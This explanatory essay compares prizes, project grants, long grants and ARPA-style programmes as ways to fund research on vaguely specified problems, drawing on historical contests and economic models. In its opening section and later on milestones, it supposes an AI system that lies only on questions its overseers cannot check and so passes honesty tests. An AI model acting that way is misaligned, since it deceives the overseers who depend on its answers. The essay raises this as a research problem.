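# How prizes and large grants affect research on hard, vaguely specified problems

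## Vaguely specified problems and the ways of paying for work on them

Governments, foundations and companies pay for research by offering prizes, making grants, and sometimes hiring a person to run a whole programme and choose its projects. Each of these is easier to do well when the funder can describe success beforehand, which is possible for some research problems but not for others.

Unproved theorems are among the most clearly specified research problems. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven open problems in mathematics in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On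 the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, produced by one of the company's internal AI systems. Outside mathematicians still had to check the proof, but they did not have to decide what it should prove, because the institute had already listed, by letter, the statements that would resolve the problem. OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*

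One vaguely specified problem is how to make an AI system reliably honest when it is more capable than its overseers. People can check the system's answers only on questions they can settle themselves. On other questions, a true answer and a skilful falsehood may look the same to them, and a perfect record on the easy questions does not rule out deceit on the hard ones. It is also unclear whether a system deceives a user by leaving out something the user would have wanted to know, or how many false answers in a million would still count as reliable. Researchers have described parts of the problem, such as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows, but nobody has a test for the whole problem.

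A vaguely specified problem is one for which nobody can write down in advance a test that every good solution would pass and every bad one would fail. For example, a system that lies only when its answers can't be checked would pass a test of honesty that used only checkable questions, and a good solution of an unexpected kind would fail a test that required one particular method.

### Ill-structured and wicked problems

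Two papers from 1973 describe problems of this sort, and they locate the difficulty in different places. Herbert Simon, an economist and an early researcher in artificial intelligence, wanted to know whether computers could work on problems that people usually call ill structured. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
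2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between.
3. The solver can represent the possible moves from one state to the next.
4. The solver can represent whatever it may learn about the problem along the way.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver's model of that world is completely accurate.
6. All this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

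A problem is ill structured to the extent that it lacks these marks. Proving a theorem in formal logic seems to be an extreme example of a well-structured problem, since it has the first mark whenever a mechanical proof checker is available. Simon doubted that even this was fully well structured, because a good prover may borrow an analogy from another proof or step outside the formal language, and nobody can list such resources before the work starts.

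Simon's example of an ill structured problem is an architect designing a house. The client supplies a family size and a budget, but there are no criteria yet for choosing the right house. The architect finds them during the work. When the architect thinks about heating, handbooks supply an indoor temperature to maintain and a lowest outdoor temperature to expect, and that part of the job becomes an ordinary engineering problem. The parts are well structured ("in the small"), while the design as a whole is ill structured ("in the large"). Simon concluded that there is no real boundary between the two kinds of problem, because people give problems their structure while preparing to solve them. He also saw a risk in working piece by piece, because a later decision can undo an earlier one unnoticed, so that the finished house violates a requirement it once met. A funder who divides a vague problem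 into clear pieces runs the same risk.

The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, writing about social policy, were less hopeful. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), they argued that policies cannot be meaningfully correct or false, because a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good to measure them against. They called such policy problems wicked. Simon's architect starts without a criterion and acquires one by working, but the people affected by a wicked problem want different things, and further analysis will not make them agree.

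The honesty problem seems to partly fit both Simon's account and Rittel and Webber's. Researchers may well find a way to measure whether a model's answer matches its internal estimate, which would be the kind of progress Simon described. But how much a system may leave unsaid depends partly on what people want from it, and Rittel and Webber's pessimism is more justified there.

### Stating a goal and checking a result

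Specifying a problem means stating, before work begins, what would count as success, and verifying a result means checking whether it succeeded. It is surprisingly common for one to be easy when the other is hard.

| | People can check a result at reasonable cost | People can hardly check a result |
|---|---|---|
| **The funder can state the goal** | Improve the accuracy of a film recommendation algorithm | Prove that Yang–Mills theory exists, when the proof runs to 1,147 pages |
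| **The funder cannot state the goal** | Design a house that suits a particular client | Make an AI system that is more capable than its overseers reliably honest |

In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to any team that could improve its recommendation algorithm. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) explains that the contest worked smoothly because Netflix gave entrants a large set of training data and a single number to beat, which anyone could compute. That number was the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual values.

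Another of the Clay problems is whether Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that a model had proved part of the answer. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists checks it. Medicine has similar goals. A funder can easily say that it wants patients with some disease to live longer, but Azoulay and Li point out that the gain takes a long time to appear and is hard to trace to a particular grant.

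A problem can move between the cells as the tools for checking improve. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof with a second version in Lean, software that checks every logical step of an argument. A Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof would presumably shift that problem to the left. But according to Hindustan Times, Lean establishes only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and a person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. The newspaper also reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that OpenAI's Lean code and written paper do not match, although Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution.

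Mathematicians also want more than a correct proof. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics. They have a point that applies to prizes generally, because stating a theorem to be proved specifies the task of finding out whether it is true precisely, but specifies the task of helping people understand why poorly.

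The lower row contains the vaguely specified problems. A client who could not have described the right house may recognize it on walking in. That judgment can be wrong, and Simon mentions that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked. For some work, people cannot recognize a good result until years later. In the 1960s the US National Science Foundation supported the discovery of a heat-tolerant bacterium in Yellowstone National Park, which Azoulay and Li describe as exactly the sort of project that critics call wasteful. Two decades later the organism made possible the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA.

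### Five ways to pay

Funding instruments differ in who names the problem, who loses out when the work fails, and when the money arrives.

| Instrument | Who names the problem | Who bears the cost of failure | When the funder pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | The funder | The entrants | After someone succeeds or wins |
| Recognition prize | The researcher | The researcher, or whoever paid for the work | After the work, sometimes decades after |
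| Project grant | The researcher, within the funder's field | The funder | Before the work, usually for a few years |
| Long grant to a person or centre | The researcher, who may change course | The funder | Before the work, for about five years or more |
| ARPA-style programme | The programme director | The funder, who can stop a project early | In stages, as the work proceeds |

An inducement prize is a reward that a funder announces in advance for whoever meets a stated goal or is judged best. The Netflix contest drew more than 2,000 teams, far more than any grant committee could have supported, and the entrants paid for the failed attempts themselves. A recognition prize, such as the Fields Medal, honours past work and announces no goal, so it can influence research only through the hope of winning it or through what winners do afterwards.

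Azoulay and Li define grants as upfront payments for research output that nobody can fully specify or write into a contract. The funder cannot ask for the money back if the project fails. A project grant pays for a particular plan. The standard grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) run for three to five years, and most American life-science laboratories depend on renewing them. A long grant funds a person or a centre and leaves the plan open. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, initially supports its investigators for five years, and at the first renewal it mostly assesses whether they have used their freedom to explore new directions. People have argued over the two forms since at least 1937, when Alan Gregg of the Rockefeller Foundation complained that project grants would turn the foundation into a dispensary of "chicken feed".

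An ARPA-style programme is named after the Advanced Research Projects Agency of the US Department of Defense, now DARPA. It is a time-limited research programme whose director designs it, picks the projects, and may redirect or stop them. For example, ARPA-E, the equivalent agency for energy, noticed a gap in research on semiconductor materials and created the SWITCHES programme to address it. Before the agency approves such a programme, other directors and outside experts criticise the proposal and the director revises it. Even if the problem is vague when the director takes it up, it is much more definite by the time researchers receive it.

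It matters who bears the risk of failure because a funder can pool risks that would ruin an individual. If each of $n$ independent projects succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$. For 200,000 projects that each have a one in 100,000 chance, this is about 86 per cent. (Azoulay and Li use nearly this example, but they print the chance for each project as 0.00001 per cent, which would give only about 2 per cent. The error doesn't affect their point.) A rich enough funder might sensibly pay for all of these projects, even though no sensible researcher would stake a career on one of them.

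Azoulay and Li conclude that prizes suit goals that a funder can spell out, and that grants suit exploratory work. That seems right for prizes with a fixed target. But a funder can also offer a prize for the best entry and let the judges decide what "best" means. The funder then doesn't need a full specification, but the prize depends entirely on the judges being able to tell how good an entry is. This kind of prize therefore helps with the house but may not help with the honest AI system.

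### How anyone could tell what the money did

The two outcomes of interest are the quality of research, meaning how much a result is worth to its field, and its direction, meaning which questions and methods researchers choose. Studies can't observe quality directly, so they count citations, patents or later uses of an idea, or ask experts for ratings. Each of these proxies has its own weaknesses. To measure direction, studies look for signs that researchers have taken up new questions or methods. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews ways of doing this, which include looking for three kinds of papers: those that cite a new combination of journals, those that introduce new words or phrases, and those that later authors cite instead of the earlier work. These measures identify research that has a better chance of becoming a breakthrough, but whether it does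 is only clear afterwards.

Suppose that a study has settled on a measure and finds that grant winners score higher than losers. The funder was trying to choose good people, so they would probably have scored higher anyway. Write $Y_1$ for what a researcher produces with the money and $Y_0$ for what the same researcher would have produced without it. The average gap between winners and losers is then

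$$\underbrace{E[Y_1-Y_0\mid \text{won}]}_{\text{treatment effect}}+\underbrace{E[Y_0\mid \text{won}]-E[Y_0\mid \text{lost}]}_{\text{selection effect}}$$

The treatment effect is the difference the money made, and the selection effect is the difference between winners and other applicants that existed before the money arrived. The selection effect can be positive or negative. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study of the European Research Council in which applicants with a record of highly novel papers were less likely to win. Simply comparing winners with other applicants in that case would make the grants look worse for novelty than they were.

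One remedy is to compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. Many funders rank applications and fund them in order until the money runs out, so applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike. Azoulay and Li cite a study that used this method on small firms applying to the US Department of Energy, and it found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. The method gives persuasive evidence about applicants near the cutoff but doesn't measure how funding affects the outstanding ones far above it, who may be the people a funder of hard problems cares about most.

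Where there is no usable cutoff line, researchers build a matched control group of scientists who resemble the winners in education, field and past output but had no funding or a different kind. A well-known comparison of HHMI investigators with NIH grantees uses this method. Researchers can match only on recorded traits, and databases rarely include ambition or taste in problems. Franzoni and Veugelers note that the HHMI comparison leaves it unclear how much of the difference came from the way HHMI chooses people and how much from the terms of its grants.

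In a funding lottery, the funder screens out weak applications and draws the winners at random from the rest, so that winners and losers differ only by chance. Azoulay and Li favour such experiments but acknowledge that results take years, and that a trial has to be very large to detect a difference when a few exceptional successes account for most of the value.

Even with a perfect lottery, comparing winners with losers has two problems. First, losing may itself change what the losers do. In the European study, part of the apparent benefit to young winners arose because rejected applicants cut back on highly novel work, perhaps to prepare a safer application. Second, a grant that lets a scientist publish ahead of a rival can greatly improve her record while adding little to her field, which would have had the result anyway. For that reason, Azoulay and Li suggest sometimes comparing whole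 fields instead of individuals. This is more important for inducement prizes than for grants, because a prize affects everyone who enters, and comparing winners with losers would miss most of its effect.

### Four views and four questions

Advocates of prizes hold that funders should pay only for results and let anyone try. Advocates of long grants hold that researchers will explore only if they have years of secure funding and can fail without losing it. Advocates of ARPA-style programmes would give an expert director the authority to turn a vague problem into definite ones and revise them as results come in. Sceptics reply that rewards of any strength draw researchers towards whatever is measurable and away from the problem the funder had in mind.

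Four questions of fact divide them:

- Do stronger rewards improve open-ended work, or only work whose goal is already clear?
- Can judges recognise good work on a problem that nobody has managed to state?
- Does money change what researchers study, or does it mostly go to people who were studying it already?
- Do larger grants buy better research than the same sum in smaller ones?

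## The case for prizes that pay only for results

Before any work begins, a grant committee must decide which applicants could solve the problem and whether their plans make sense. On a hard problem, there may be nobody who knows, so the committee has to guess. Advocates of prizes think funders can often avoid these guesses. The Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (2006) summarises a proposal by Thomas Kalil of the University of California, Berkeley, for the US government to use inducement prizes much more. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (2022), a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird follow Kalil in pointing out that a prize funder need not decide how to reach the goal or who should try.

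Since anyone can enter, a prize can attract people whom no committee would have considered. When the British Parliament offered a reward in 1714 for a method of finding longitude at sea, many astronomers expected the solution to be astronomical, but the most successful entrant was John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking. Some evidence suggests that outsiders do well more generally. Rethink Priorities describes a study by Jeppesen and Lakhani of 166 scientific challenges on an online platform, in which people whose field was far from the problem were more likely to solve it. But companies may well post a problem on such a platform only after their own specialists have failed, which would make insiders look less capable than they are.

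Prizes also let several approaches run at once, mostly at the entrants' expense. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a spacecraft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that 26 teams spent more than $100 million between them trying to win it. Rethink Priorities guesses that large prizes typically draw in two to ten times their own value, but it did not check the underlying figures, and one estimate for the X Prize is 40 times. The economic historian Zorina Khan objects that the losers' spending is still a cost to society, even if the funder doesn't bear it. That seems right, although losing teams may learn something useful or sell what they have built. How much others benefit depends a lot on whether those teams publish. *Innovation inducement prizes* (Williams,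 2012) cites several authors who worry that people competing for a prize will keep secret what grant holders would have shared.

Prizes also give researchers a reason to work hard even when the funder cannot see their effort. Rietzke (2015), in *Push or Pull?*, explains that a grant subsidises research inputs and may reward a researcher whatever the result, while a prize rewards only the output.

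The case for prizes assumes that the funder knows what the result is worth. In *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, Wright (1983) compared patents, prizes and research contracts according to what the government and researchers each know. As Williams summarises the argument, if both know a project's costs and benefits, a prize or a contract is better than a patent, provided that raising the money through taxes does less harm than monopoly prices would. A patent may be better if the researchers know more than the government and the government has to set its terms before learning what they know. Under a patent, a firm won't develop an invention it expects to be worthless, whereas a government may already have promised a reward for it. A funder offering a prize therefore doesn't need to know who can solve a problem or how, but does need to know what would count as solving it.

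### Ten teams and one prize

Suppose a funder offers $1 million for the solution to a problem and ten teams try, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent. A committee that gave a grant to only one of these teams would have a 10 per cent chance of getting a solution. If several teams succeed, suppose each of them is equally likely to get the money. Each team's expected winnings are then a tenth of 65 per cent of $1 million, or about $65,000.

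Now suppose that the problem is vague, and that there is only an even chance that the judges understand it well enough to recognise a true solution. The prize is then worth half as much to each team, or about $33,000. With $n$ teams, a chance $p$ of success for each, a prize of $V$ and a chance $r$ that the judges can recognise success, each team can expect to win

$$\frac{rV\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]}{n}$$

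(If the judges instead make a separate, independent mistake about half of the true solutions, a team sometimes profits from a mistake about its rival, and the figure is about $40,000.)

Teams that care only about money will enter if they expect to win more than they spend. Suppose an attempt costs $40,000. If the judges are certain to recognise a solution, 22 teams can enter before the next one would expect to lose money, and the chance that somebody solves the problem is 90 per cent. If the problem is so vague that the judges have only an even chance of recognising a solution, five teams enter, and the chance that somebody solves it falls to 41 per cent. Vagueness therefore deters most of the teams before judging begins. The funder could bring them back by doubling the prize, but that would not make the judges any better at recognising a solution.

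Judges can also accept something that doesn't work. Suppose they recognise every true solution but also accept one failed attempt in ten. If one team in ten succeeds, ten teams will produce, on average, one true solution and 0.9 failures that pass, so nearly half of the awards will go to failures. If all ten teams fail, the funder still has a 65 per cent chance of paying at least one of them. The claim that failure costs the funder little therefore depends on judges rarely accepting failed attempts.

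The calculation also assumes that the teams are independent. If all ten try the same method, and that method has a 10 per cent chance of working, ten teams are hardly better than one. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, modelled a firm that posts a problem and rewards the best solution. Earlier economists had warned against large contests, because each entrant works less hard when there are many rivals. Terwiesch and Xu showed that the firm may still gain from more entrants, because it gets a more diverse set of solutions and needs only one good one. If the quality of entries follows a bell curve, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. A large contest is most useful when the entries vary widely, which they probably will when nobody knows which approach is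 right. This favours prizes for hard problems, as long as somebody can tell which entry is best.

### A century of farm machinery

The best evidence that inducement prizes cause innovation comes from Brunt and colleagues' study of the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual shows between 1839 and 1939. A year before each show, the society announced which kinds of machine it would reward, such as ploughs, reapers or steam engines, and what it would give. Inventors entered 15,032 inventions over the century, and 1,986 of them won awards. The judges tested reapers on working farms, and the society's engineer invented an instrument to measure the force needed to pull each plough.

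From 1856 to 1872 the society followed a fixed rotation, rewarding machines for tillage and drainage one year, machines for cultivating and harvesting crops the next, and machines for preparing crops and cattle food the year after that. Without the rotation, comparing prizes with patents would be misleading, because the society might have offered prizes in fields where inventors were already making rapid progress. If patents for ploughs rose when it was their turn, the prizes were probably the reason, since good ideas for ploughs are unlikely to have arrived every third year by coincidence.

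Prizes attracted entrants. Brunt and colleagues found that, over the whole century, doubling the prize money in a category was associated with 7 per cent more entrants, and an extra medal with 12 per cent more. The number of cash prizes seems to have mattered more than their size. Doubling the number was associated with 23 per cent more entrants, while making each prize larger was associated with slightly fewer.

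The effect on patents is less certain, and over the whole century it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the rotation years, doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1 per cent more patents, and a gold medal with 12 to 16 per cent more. To allow for quality, Brunt and colleagues also counted only the patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force. A gold medal was associated with 23 per cent more of these, though that estimate weakened once they accounted for prize money. It is odd that the effect appears only in the rotation years, because they were examined out of concern that the other years might exaggerate it. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation gave inventors longer to prepare, which is plausible. Still, the estimates come from ten categories of machine over 17 years, and the society announced only 16 gold medals in the whole century.

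Medals probably did better than money because the cash prizes were small. The average cash prize was about a third of the price of a single machine, and manufacturers complained in 1848 that even the winners didn't recover their costs. Winners did gain an advertisement that farmers trusted. A medal for research doesn't attract customers in this way, although a good reputation among colleagues may be a partial substitute.

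The prizes might also have just moved inventors from one kind of machine to another. Brunt and colleagues therefore followed individual inventors through the rotation years. Of the 454 people who entered at least twice, 95 switched to a different category, but prizes had no detectable effect on the odds of switching. Gold medals also went with more patents from inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because the announcements told everyone which machines farmers needed. This is fairly good evidence against large-scale redirection. It doesn't exclude a smaller amount, because the estimates for medals were imprecise. Inventors could also have kept a finished plough back until its year came round, or taken out patents because they were afraid that visitors to the show would copy them, and Brunt and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. (A funder who wants more people to work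 on a neglected problem might be quite happy with redirection.)

These trials were expensive. An 1878 estimate put their cost at £2,000 a year, while the society awarded about £13,300 in prize money over the whole century, at 1871 prices. It eventually held fewer competitions, largely because of the cost. A prize may cost its funder little when every entry fails, but someone still has to test the entries, and that costs money even when the test is as simple as measuring how well a machine cuts wheat.

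Kudymowa and colleagues found no other study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation. They trust the direction of the effect but doubt that much can be learned about modern prizes from Victorian farm machinery. Williams warns against judging prizes by how many find a winner, because somebody might have reached the goal without the prize. All but a handful of about 200 prizes on one list had found a winner. She gives the example of the Archon X Prize, which offered $10 million for sequencing 100 human genomes quickly and cheaply. Several firms were already investing in faster sequencing before the announcement, so even a winner would not have proved that the prize had worked. The X Prize Foundation cancelled the contest in 2013, on the grounds that the industry was already moving toward the goal without it.

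### Four contests and their tests of success

Case studies show what happens when a funder has to turn a goal into a test, though they can't show what would have happened without a prize.

| Contest | What an entrant had to do | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| Longitude Prize (1714) | Find longitude to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies, by a method "practicable and useful at sea" | Whether other people could make the device |
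| DARPA Grand Challenge (2004 and 2005) | Drive a vehicle with no human control across a desert course faster than anyone else, in under ten hours | Traffic, pedestrians and road signs |
| Netflix Prize (2006–2009) | Cut the error in predicting film ratings by 10 per cent | The cost of running the algorithm, and whether customers liked the results |
| Vesuvius Challenge (2023) | Read four passages of 140 characters inside an unopened Roman scroll, with 85 per cent of the characters legible | Whether the method would work on other scrolls |

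The Longitude Prize set an exact target for accuracy, but the commissioners and Harrison disagreed about whether his method was "practicable and useful". In 1764 his fourth timekeeper, a large watch, found the longitude of Barbados to within about ten miles, much better than the half degree required for the full £20,000. The commissioners weren't satisfied, because nobody knew whether other craftsmen could copy it. They had a point, since one watch that nobody could reproduce would have been of little use to the navy. In 1765 Parliament changed the terms so that Harrison would get half the money for explaining how the watch worked and the rest only when others had made more of them. He waited until 1773 for the last payment, and Brunt and colleagues mention that even then he did not get the full amount. The prize was also partly a grant, because the commissioners advanced Harrison more than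 £4,000 over several decades to continue his work.

DARPA's test was much harder to argue about. In 2004 no vehicle got further than about seven miles along a 142-mile course, and DARPA kept its $1 million. The following year it offered $2 million, five vehicles finished, and a team from Stanford won. Rethink Priorities describes research by Sigurdson that compared scientists who took part in the 2005 contest with similar scientists who did not. Over the next ten years, participants had 31 per cent more distinct coauthors per year and worked more often with people from other disciplines. This is some evidence that a contest can change how people do research, though more coauthors may not mean better research. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town, where the vehicles had to obey traffic laws. This was closer to what people want from a driverless car, but DARPA needed judges to penalise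 bad driving.

Netflix had the cleanest test of all, because it could compute the error score described in the previous section on a hidden set of ratings. A team passed the 10 per cent mark in 2009 and won the $1 million. Netflix used two methods from an earlier stage of the contest, but it never used the full winning system. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy had not seemed worth the engineering effort, and that by then the company had moved from posting DVDs to streaming. The judges verified the result perfectly, but Netflix had specified something slightly different from what it needed. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, make a similar complaint that prizes in general have spurred research, but usually for demonstrations instead of products that many people could use.

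The Vesuvius Challenge was a competition to read scrolls that the eruption of AD 79 had turned to charcoal, which fall apart if anyone tries to unroll them. The organisers published X-ray scans and offered $700,000 to whoever could read enough of the text by the end of 2023, and a team of three students won. Nobody knew beforehand what the scrolls said or what method would work. But specialists in ancient papyri can recognise Greek prose when they see it, and a long passage of sensible Greek would be very hard to produce by accident.

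In all four contests, the judges could compare the entries with something that already existed and didn't depend on anyone's theory of the problem, such as the position of Barbados or the grammar of Greek. An equivalent for a vaguely specified problem is much harder to think of.

### Prizes for goals that nobody can state

Many advocates of prizes accept the objection that a funder can't offer a prize for something it can't describe. Williams reports that Kalil himself thought inducement prizes would not work for long-term, fundamental research, because the goal is often impossible to specify, and she finds that economists widely agree.

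Writing a longer specification may not help. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that poor countries could use. The test had to be 99 per cent accurate and cost less than 25 cents, and health workers with a primary education had to be able to interpret it after two hours' training. Nobody claimed the money. Kalil blamed the number of requirements, but Williams notes that it is hard to know whether a bigger prize would have worked. A specification can also be too loose. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator, and Whirlpool met the technical requirements a year later. But most of the money depended on selling 250,000 refrigerators by 1997, and Whirlpool sold too few. The sales target stopped the funders from paying for a refrigerator that few people wanted. Market tests like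 this work well for products, but most research has no customers who could replace the judges.

Another answer is to pay for milestones. The Vesuvius organisers gave $40,000 for the first ten legible letters and smaller prizes for useful software, and they required winners to publish their methods so that everyone could build on them. The publication rule deals with much of the worry about secrecy, and the early payments help people who can't afford to work for years without pay. But the funder has to know that the milestones lead to the goal. Ten letters are obviously a step towards a paragraph, whereas a method that catches an AI system lying about checkable questions may or may not be a step towards catching it on uncheckable ones. Milestones also bring back some of the risk of a grant, because the funder may pay and never get the final result. The Google Lunar X Prize paid out more than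 $5 million for intermediate achievements, but no team reached the Moon before the contest closed in 2018.

A funder can also leave the decision to judges, as several prizes for AI alignment research have done. The Royal Agricultural Society did this in 1856, when it offered £500 for the steam cultivator that turned over the soil "in the most efficient manner". Its judges could refuse to give a prize. In 1877 they decided that no sheaf-binding machine deserved the gold medal, and the next year they gave it to an improved version of one of them. But when judges decide, entrants have to predict what the judges will like. Khan's history of early prizes, as Rethink Priorities summarises it, describes many committees that decided inconsistently and in private. In the ten-team example, teams that distrust the judges will use a low value of $r$, and many of them won't enter.

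The most radical design is to announce no goal and pay afterwards for whatever turns out to be valuable. The society announced 205 silver medals over the century but awarded 498, because its judges could also reward good machines that nobody had thought to ask for. Governments have also bought inventions after the fact. France acquired the patent on Daguerreotype photography in 1839 and let everyone use it. Williams describes a proposal by Michael Kremer to set the price of such purchases by auction. The government would pay a little more than the winning bid and put most of the inventions in the public domain, but it would sell a few, chosen at random, to the highest bidders, to give bidders a reason to bid honestly.

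Researchers must pay for the work themselves until a retrospective award arrives, and must trust the funder to keep a promise it has little reason to keep once the work exists. Waiting helps with vaguely specified problems because later judges know more, but it also makes the reward worth less. The value of the heat-tolerant bacterium from Yellowstone took about twenty years to become clear. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $1 million in twenty years is worth about $377,000 today, so each of the ten teams would value its chance at less than $25,000 even if the judges were then certain to recognise a solution. A team would do better with judges who decide today and have an even chance of being right, unless the certain verdict came within about 14 years.

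## The case for long grants that tolerate failure

Researchers who compete for a prize pay for their own failures, so they have a reason to prefer methods that usually work. A short grant covers the cost of failure, but its holder may be just as cautious because they will soon need results to get another grant. Advocates of long grants think this caution seriously hinders work on hard problems, because the methods that usually work may never solve them. They would choose good researchers, fund them for many years, and judge them only at the end.

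*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) made this argument precise with a model. Manso wrote mostly about company managers, but he also used the model to explain why universities and company research departments grant tenure.

### A known method and an untried one

In Manso's model, a funder hires a researcher for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. The researcher can use a method whose success rate everybody knows, try a new one, or make no real effort. The new method is less likely to work the first time, but if it does, the researcher has good reason to think it is the better method.

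Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 30 per cent chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The first attempt with the new method then has a $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.1$, or 31 per cent, chance of success. If it succeeds, the chance that the method is good rises to 77 per cent, and the chance that a second attempt will succeed is 64 per cent.

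The researcher tries the new method once, keeps it after a success and otherwise goes back to the known one. Let $k$ be the known method's chance of success, $q$ the new method's chance on the first attempt, and $s$ its chance after one success. Over $T$ periods, the trial is worth making if

$$(T-1)\,q\,(s-k) > k-q$$

The right-hand side is what the researcher expects to lose in the first period, 0.19 successes. The left-hand side is what she expects to gain afterwards, about 0.044 successes in each later period. She needs at least five later periods to expect to make up the loss.

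| Periods | Known method, secure funding | New method first, secure funding | Known method, renewal only after a success | New method first, renewal only after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.03 | 1.75 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.21 | 2.75 | 2.10 |

(A researcher who could also drop the new method after a later failure would do slightly better, and for her five periods would be enough.)

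Manso points out that a team has more reason to explore than one person, because every member can use what one discovers. If five researchers could all adopt the new method, one trial would be worthwhile even over two periods. But the researcher who tried it would bear the whole loss and get only a fifth of the gain. A funder who cares about a field should therefore want more exploration than its researchers would choose on their own.

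The last two columns of the table show the results if the funder reviews the work after the first period and renews the grant only after a success. The known method then does better over six periods, with 1.75 successes to 1.31 for the new method, and a longer grant widens the gap. When funding is secure, researchers who try the new method get nearly two thirds of their later successes by going back to the known method after a failure, but the review ends their funding before they can do so.

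A researcher could still use the known method until the review and explore afterwards. Academic tenure works a bit like this, and Franzoni and Veugelers cite research that found scholars produced more novel work once they had tenure. But if the funder reviews the work every period, the researcher can never safely explore.

### Paying for late success

The funder in Manso's model sees results but not methods, and wants the cheapest pay scheme that will make a researcher try a new method. It should pay nothing extra for an early success, because the known method is more likely to produce one. It should pay for success after an early failure, and pay well for two successes in a row. A researcher who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

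Sometimes the funder should even pay for an early failure. In the example, a researcher who tries the new method fails the first time in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for the known method. She succeeds twice in a row in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the known method. An early failure is therefore a better sign than two successes that she tried the new method. People who make no effort also fail, so Manso combines any payment for failure with a larger reward for later success, which an idle researcher would give up.

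Manso proves that when a new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will get a researcher to try it. If the funder rewards success in the first period, she uses the known method, and if it rewards failure, she does nothing. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also makes the known method more attractive. The funder may do best by promising to keep a researcher it would later prefer to drop.

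The researcher also has to believe that failure will be tolerated. Manso mentions a team at Bank of America that tested new services. Its managers had told it to expect 30 per cent of its experiments to fail, but only 10 per cent did in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were still trying to sell themselves to the bank and were afraid that too many failures would count against them.

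Manso also shows that the researcher must find out how the first attempt went, which is a serious difficulty when the problem is vaguely specified. Suppose she misjudges one result in five. After one apparent success, the new method has only a 47 per cent chance of succeeding next time, still worse than the known method. She would need two apparent successes in a row before switching made sense. A long grant gives her time to repeat the attempt, but it doesn't help her judge whether it worked.

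### Lemonade and gold

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Ederer and Manso tested the theory by asking people to run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, participants chose the stand's location and the lemonade's price, colour, sugar content and lemon content from more than six million combinations. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling expensive, sour, green lemonade in the business district, but admitted to never having tried another location. The most profitable strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade at the school. Participants who moved to the school had to make large changes to at least two of their other choices to match the profit from the manager's strategy.

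Ederer and Manso assigned people at random to different pay schemes. The experiment used a currency of francs, worth a cent each.

| Pay | Choices away from the business district, rounds 1–10 | At the school in round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs a round | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits in rounds 11–20 only | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are below 800 francs | 47% | 45% |
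| The same threat, with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 59% | 65% |

People who earned nothing until round 11 explored the most, and they reached the school twice as often as people who earned a share from the start. They also made more profit over the whole game, averaging 111 francs a round compared with 96. People on a fixed wage had nothing to lose by exploring either, but they spent less time on each decision and kept poorer records. This suggests that removing the penalty for failure isn't enough without a reward for later success.

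Participants could avoid dismissal by following the manager's letter, and many seem to have done so. Paying people whose games ended early appeared to undo some of the damage, but the figures for round 20 leave out everyone whose game had ended. When Ederer and Manso looked at the locations of all participants after ten rounds, the benefit of the payment was no longer statistically significant.

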